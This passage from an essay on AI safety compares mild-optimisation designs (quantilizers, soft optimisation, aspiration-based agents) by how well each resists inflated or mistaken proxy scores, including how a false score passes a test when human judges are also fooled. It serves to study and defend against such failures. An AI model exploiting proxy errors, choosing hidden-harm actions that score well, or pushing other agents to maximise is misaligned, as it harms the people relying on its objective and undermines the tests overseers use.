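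When the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, the top-ranked budget was the best choice. When they were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, true utility rose until about rank 950 and then fell sharply, so choosing the 95th-percentile budget was better than choosing the top one. In this model, buying none of a good that the household values is infinitely bad, and an agent that badly underrates a good buys almost none of it.

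In a second simulation, the agent inferred a person's preferences from a ranking of 20 examples. The option it rated highest out of 1,000 was in the top tenth by the person's actual preferences in about a quarter of 100 runs, and in the bottom fifth about as often. The post calls the second figure worse than random choice, which would give 20%, but with only 100 runs the difference could easily be chance. The simulations did not include a quantilizer, so they support trimming only as an improvement on maximising.

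### Soft optimisation

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen bases the amount of selection on how well the proxy has performed in tests. His proxy gives each plan a range of likely utilities instead of a single score. The designer tests these ranges on ordinary plans that the agent did not learn from and whose true utility people have judged.

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the proxy gave to the true value. It is large when the proxy concentrated its probability away from the true value. Gillen adds a constant to keep the error from going below zero, so the k/q limit applies, where k is now the average error under γ. The agent chooses the probabilities over plans that give the best worst-case result across all utility functions that satisfy this limit.

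A better test result therefore allows harder selection. In Gillen's toy example, q fell from 0.63 to 0.36, 0.1 and then 0.02 as information about the proxy improved. Gillen considers it an advantage that the designer can determine the limit instead of guessing it.

If the designer knows only the average size of the error, the best rule is an ordinary quantilizer, as in Taylor's game against an adversary. Gillen's agent also has an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. Suppose it expects one plan to be worth 90, give or take 2, and another to be worth 100, give or take 20. If the test result allows for errors twice that size, the plans could be worth as little as 86 and 60. The agent would favour the first plan, so this method sometimes rejects the plan with the highest expected value.

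An upper limit far above the true value makes the agent too cautious. Gillen cites a theoretical upper limit of about 16% on the error rate of an image classifier whose actual rate is about 1.8%, which is roughly a ninefold overestimate. Under the square-root rule for uniform scores, overestimating k by a factor of nine makes q three times too large.

The test misses a false score if the people who judge the test plans are also fooled. If a fraudster's worthless shares look profitable to the auditor too, the measured error will be small and the agent will select harder. The test also provides no information about plans outside the support.

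### Aiming for a target

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents that try to hit a target, called an aspiration. A satisficer with a target of ten apples may still buy a thousand, but an aspiration-based agent with the same target tries to make its expected total exactly ten.

The agent needs a model that predicts the results of its actions, which it uses to work out the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each situation. It can meet any target in between, though some ways of doing so are terrible. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial global temperature. The agent could hit the target on average by maximising the temperature with some probability and otherwise minimising it, but this would always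 cause either a runaway greenhouse effect or an ice age.

The algorithm in that post tries to avoid extremes:

1. For each action, take the total closest to the target that the agent can still expect after that action.
2. Pick one action for which this total is at or below the target, and one for which it is at or above.
3. Choose between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
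4. After seeing the result, set a new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals now possible.

Suppose an agent has to bring home 2.5 apples on average from a market that sells packs of three, and it can buy one pack or two. If it walks, it always arrives in time, so it could meet the target by staying at home one time in six and otherwise walking and buying one pack. It could also take the bus, which arrives in time only two times in three, so the expected total is between 2 and 4 apples. The target is a quarter of the way up that range. If the bus arrives in time, the agent therefore aims for 3.75 apples, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, by buying a second pack a quarter of the time. Its overall average is then two thirds of 3.75, which is 2.5.

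The proof that the algorithm always meets a feasible target assumes that the agent's model is correct. Dima and colleagues extend the method to targets that combine several measures, such as buying ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each.

Many policies can meet the same target, so the agent can favour safer ones. For example, it can prefer actions that resemble a default human policy, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause disorder in its surroundings. Dima and colleagues advise against optimising these safety measures fully, for the same reason they avoid maximising the score. Their agent would make safer actions more likely without always choosing the safest.

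An enormous false score gains a fraudster little if the agent aims for a target score. With a target of 90, an agent that averages 90 by mixing doing nothing with an action scored at a million would take that action about once in 11,000 times. The fraudster does better with a false score of 90, because an agent that picks at random among actions within 0.5 of the target then takes the harmful action one time in 12. An honest mistake in the objective can also lead the agent to a harmful action, because an action that scores exactly 90 may do any amount of hidden harm.

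This kind of agent has some reason not to build a maximiser, since a maximiser would overshoot. But it might still lead other agents to maximise something. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* leaves that problem outside the project's scope.

*Aspiration-based Q-learning* tested agents that learned by trial and error. They came close to their targets in a simple task, choosing repeatedly among options with noisy rewards, but did less well in grid environments. An agent with a target has to learn how much each action is worth, not just which action is best, as a maximiser does. When the estimates were too low, the agents collected too much reward early in each episode and later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end.

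In one version, the rescaling method performed as well as a simpler one on two tasks after training for a million steps instead of 100,000, but it still had trouble with an empty grid. The project then switched to agents that plan with a known model. The experiments measured how closely the agents hit their targets, so they are not evidence about resistance to false scores.

### What the designer has to trust

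The table gives the risk of taking the harmful action in the example. "Best lie" means the false score that suits the fraudster best, with the honest scores unchanged.

| Rule | Score of a million | Best lie | What the designer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 100% | Every score |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1% | The base distribution |
| Satisficer drawing from γ, threshold 90 | 1% | 1% | The threshold and the base distribution |
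| Scores capped at 90, ties broken at random | 1% | 1% | The cap |
| Within 10% of the best | 100% | 100% | The highest score |
| Top 1% discarded, next 10% sampled | 0% | 1% | The base distribution and where the errors are |
| Soft optimisation | At most 0.1%/q | At most 0.1%/q | The base distribution and the test of the proxy |
| Target of 90, within 0.5 | 0% | 8% | The target and the model of the environment |

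The figure for capped scores assumes that the result of every action is certain. If results were uncertain, the fraudster could make the harmful action look slightly more reliable than the others, and the agent would always take it.

Thresholds, caps and targets suit familiar tasks with a clear end, such as making one paperclip. For a task that no one has done before, the designer doesn't know what score an honest plan can reach, and if the threshold is even slightly above that level, only plans with false scores will pass. A quantilizer avoids this problem, but it needs a record of ordinary behaviour in which harm is rare. Soft optimisation also needs such a record, along with reliable judgements of how good the recorded plans were. With these, it gives the designer a principled way to set q.

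A designer who has a base distribution can also use it to check a satisficer's threshold by measuring what fraction of ordinary actions meet it. If only one in a thousand does, the satisficer is selecting as strongly as a quantilizer with q = 0.001.
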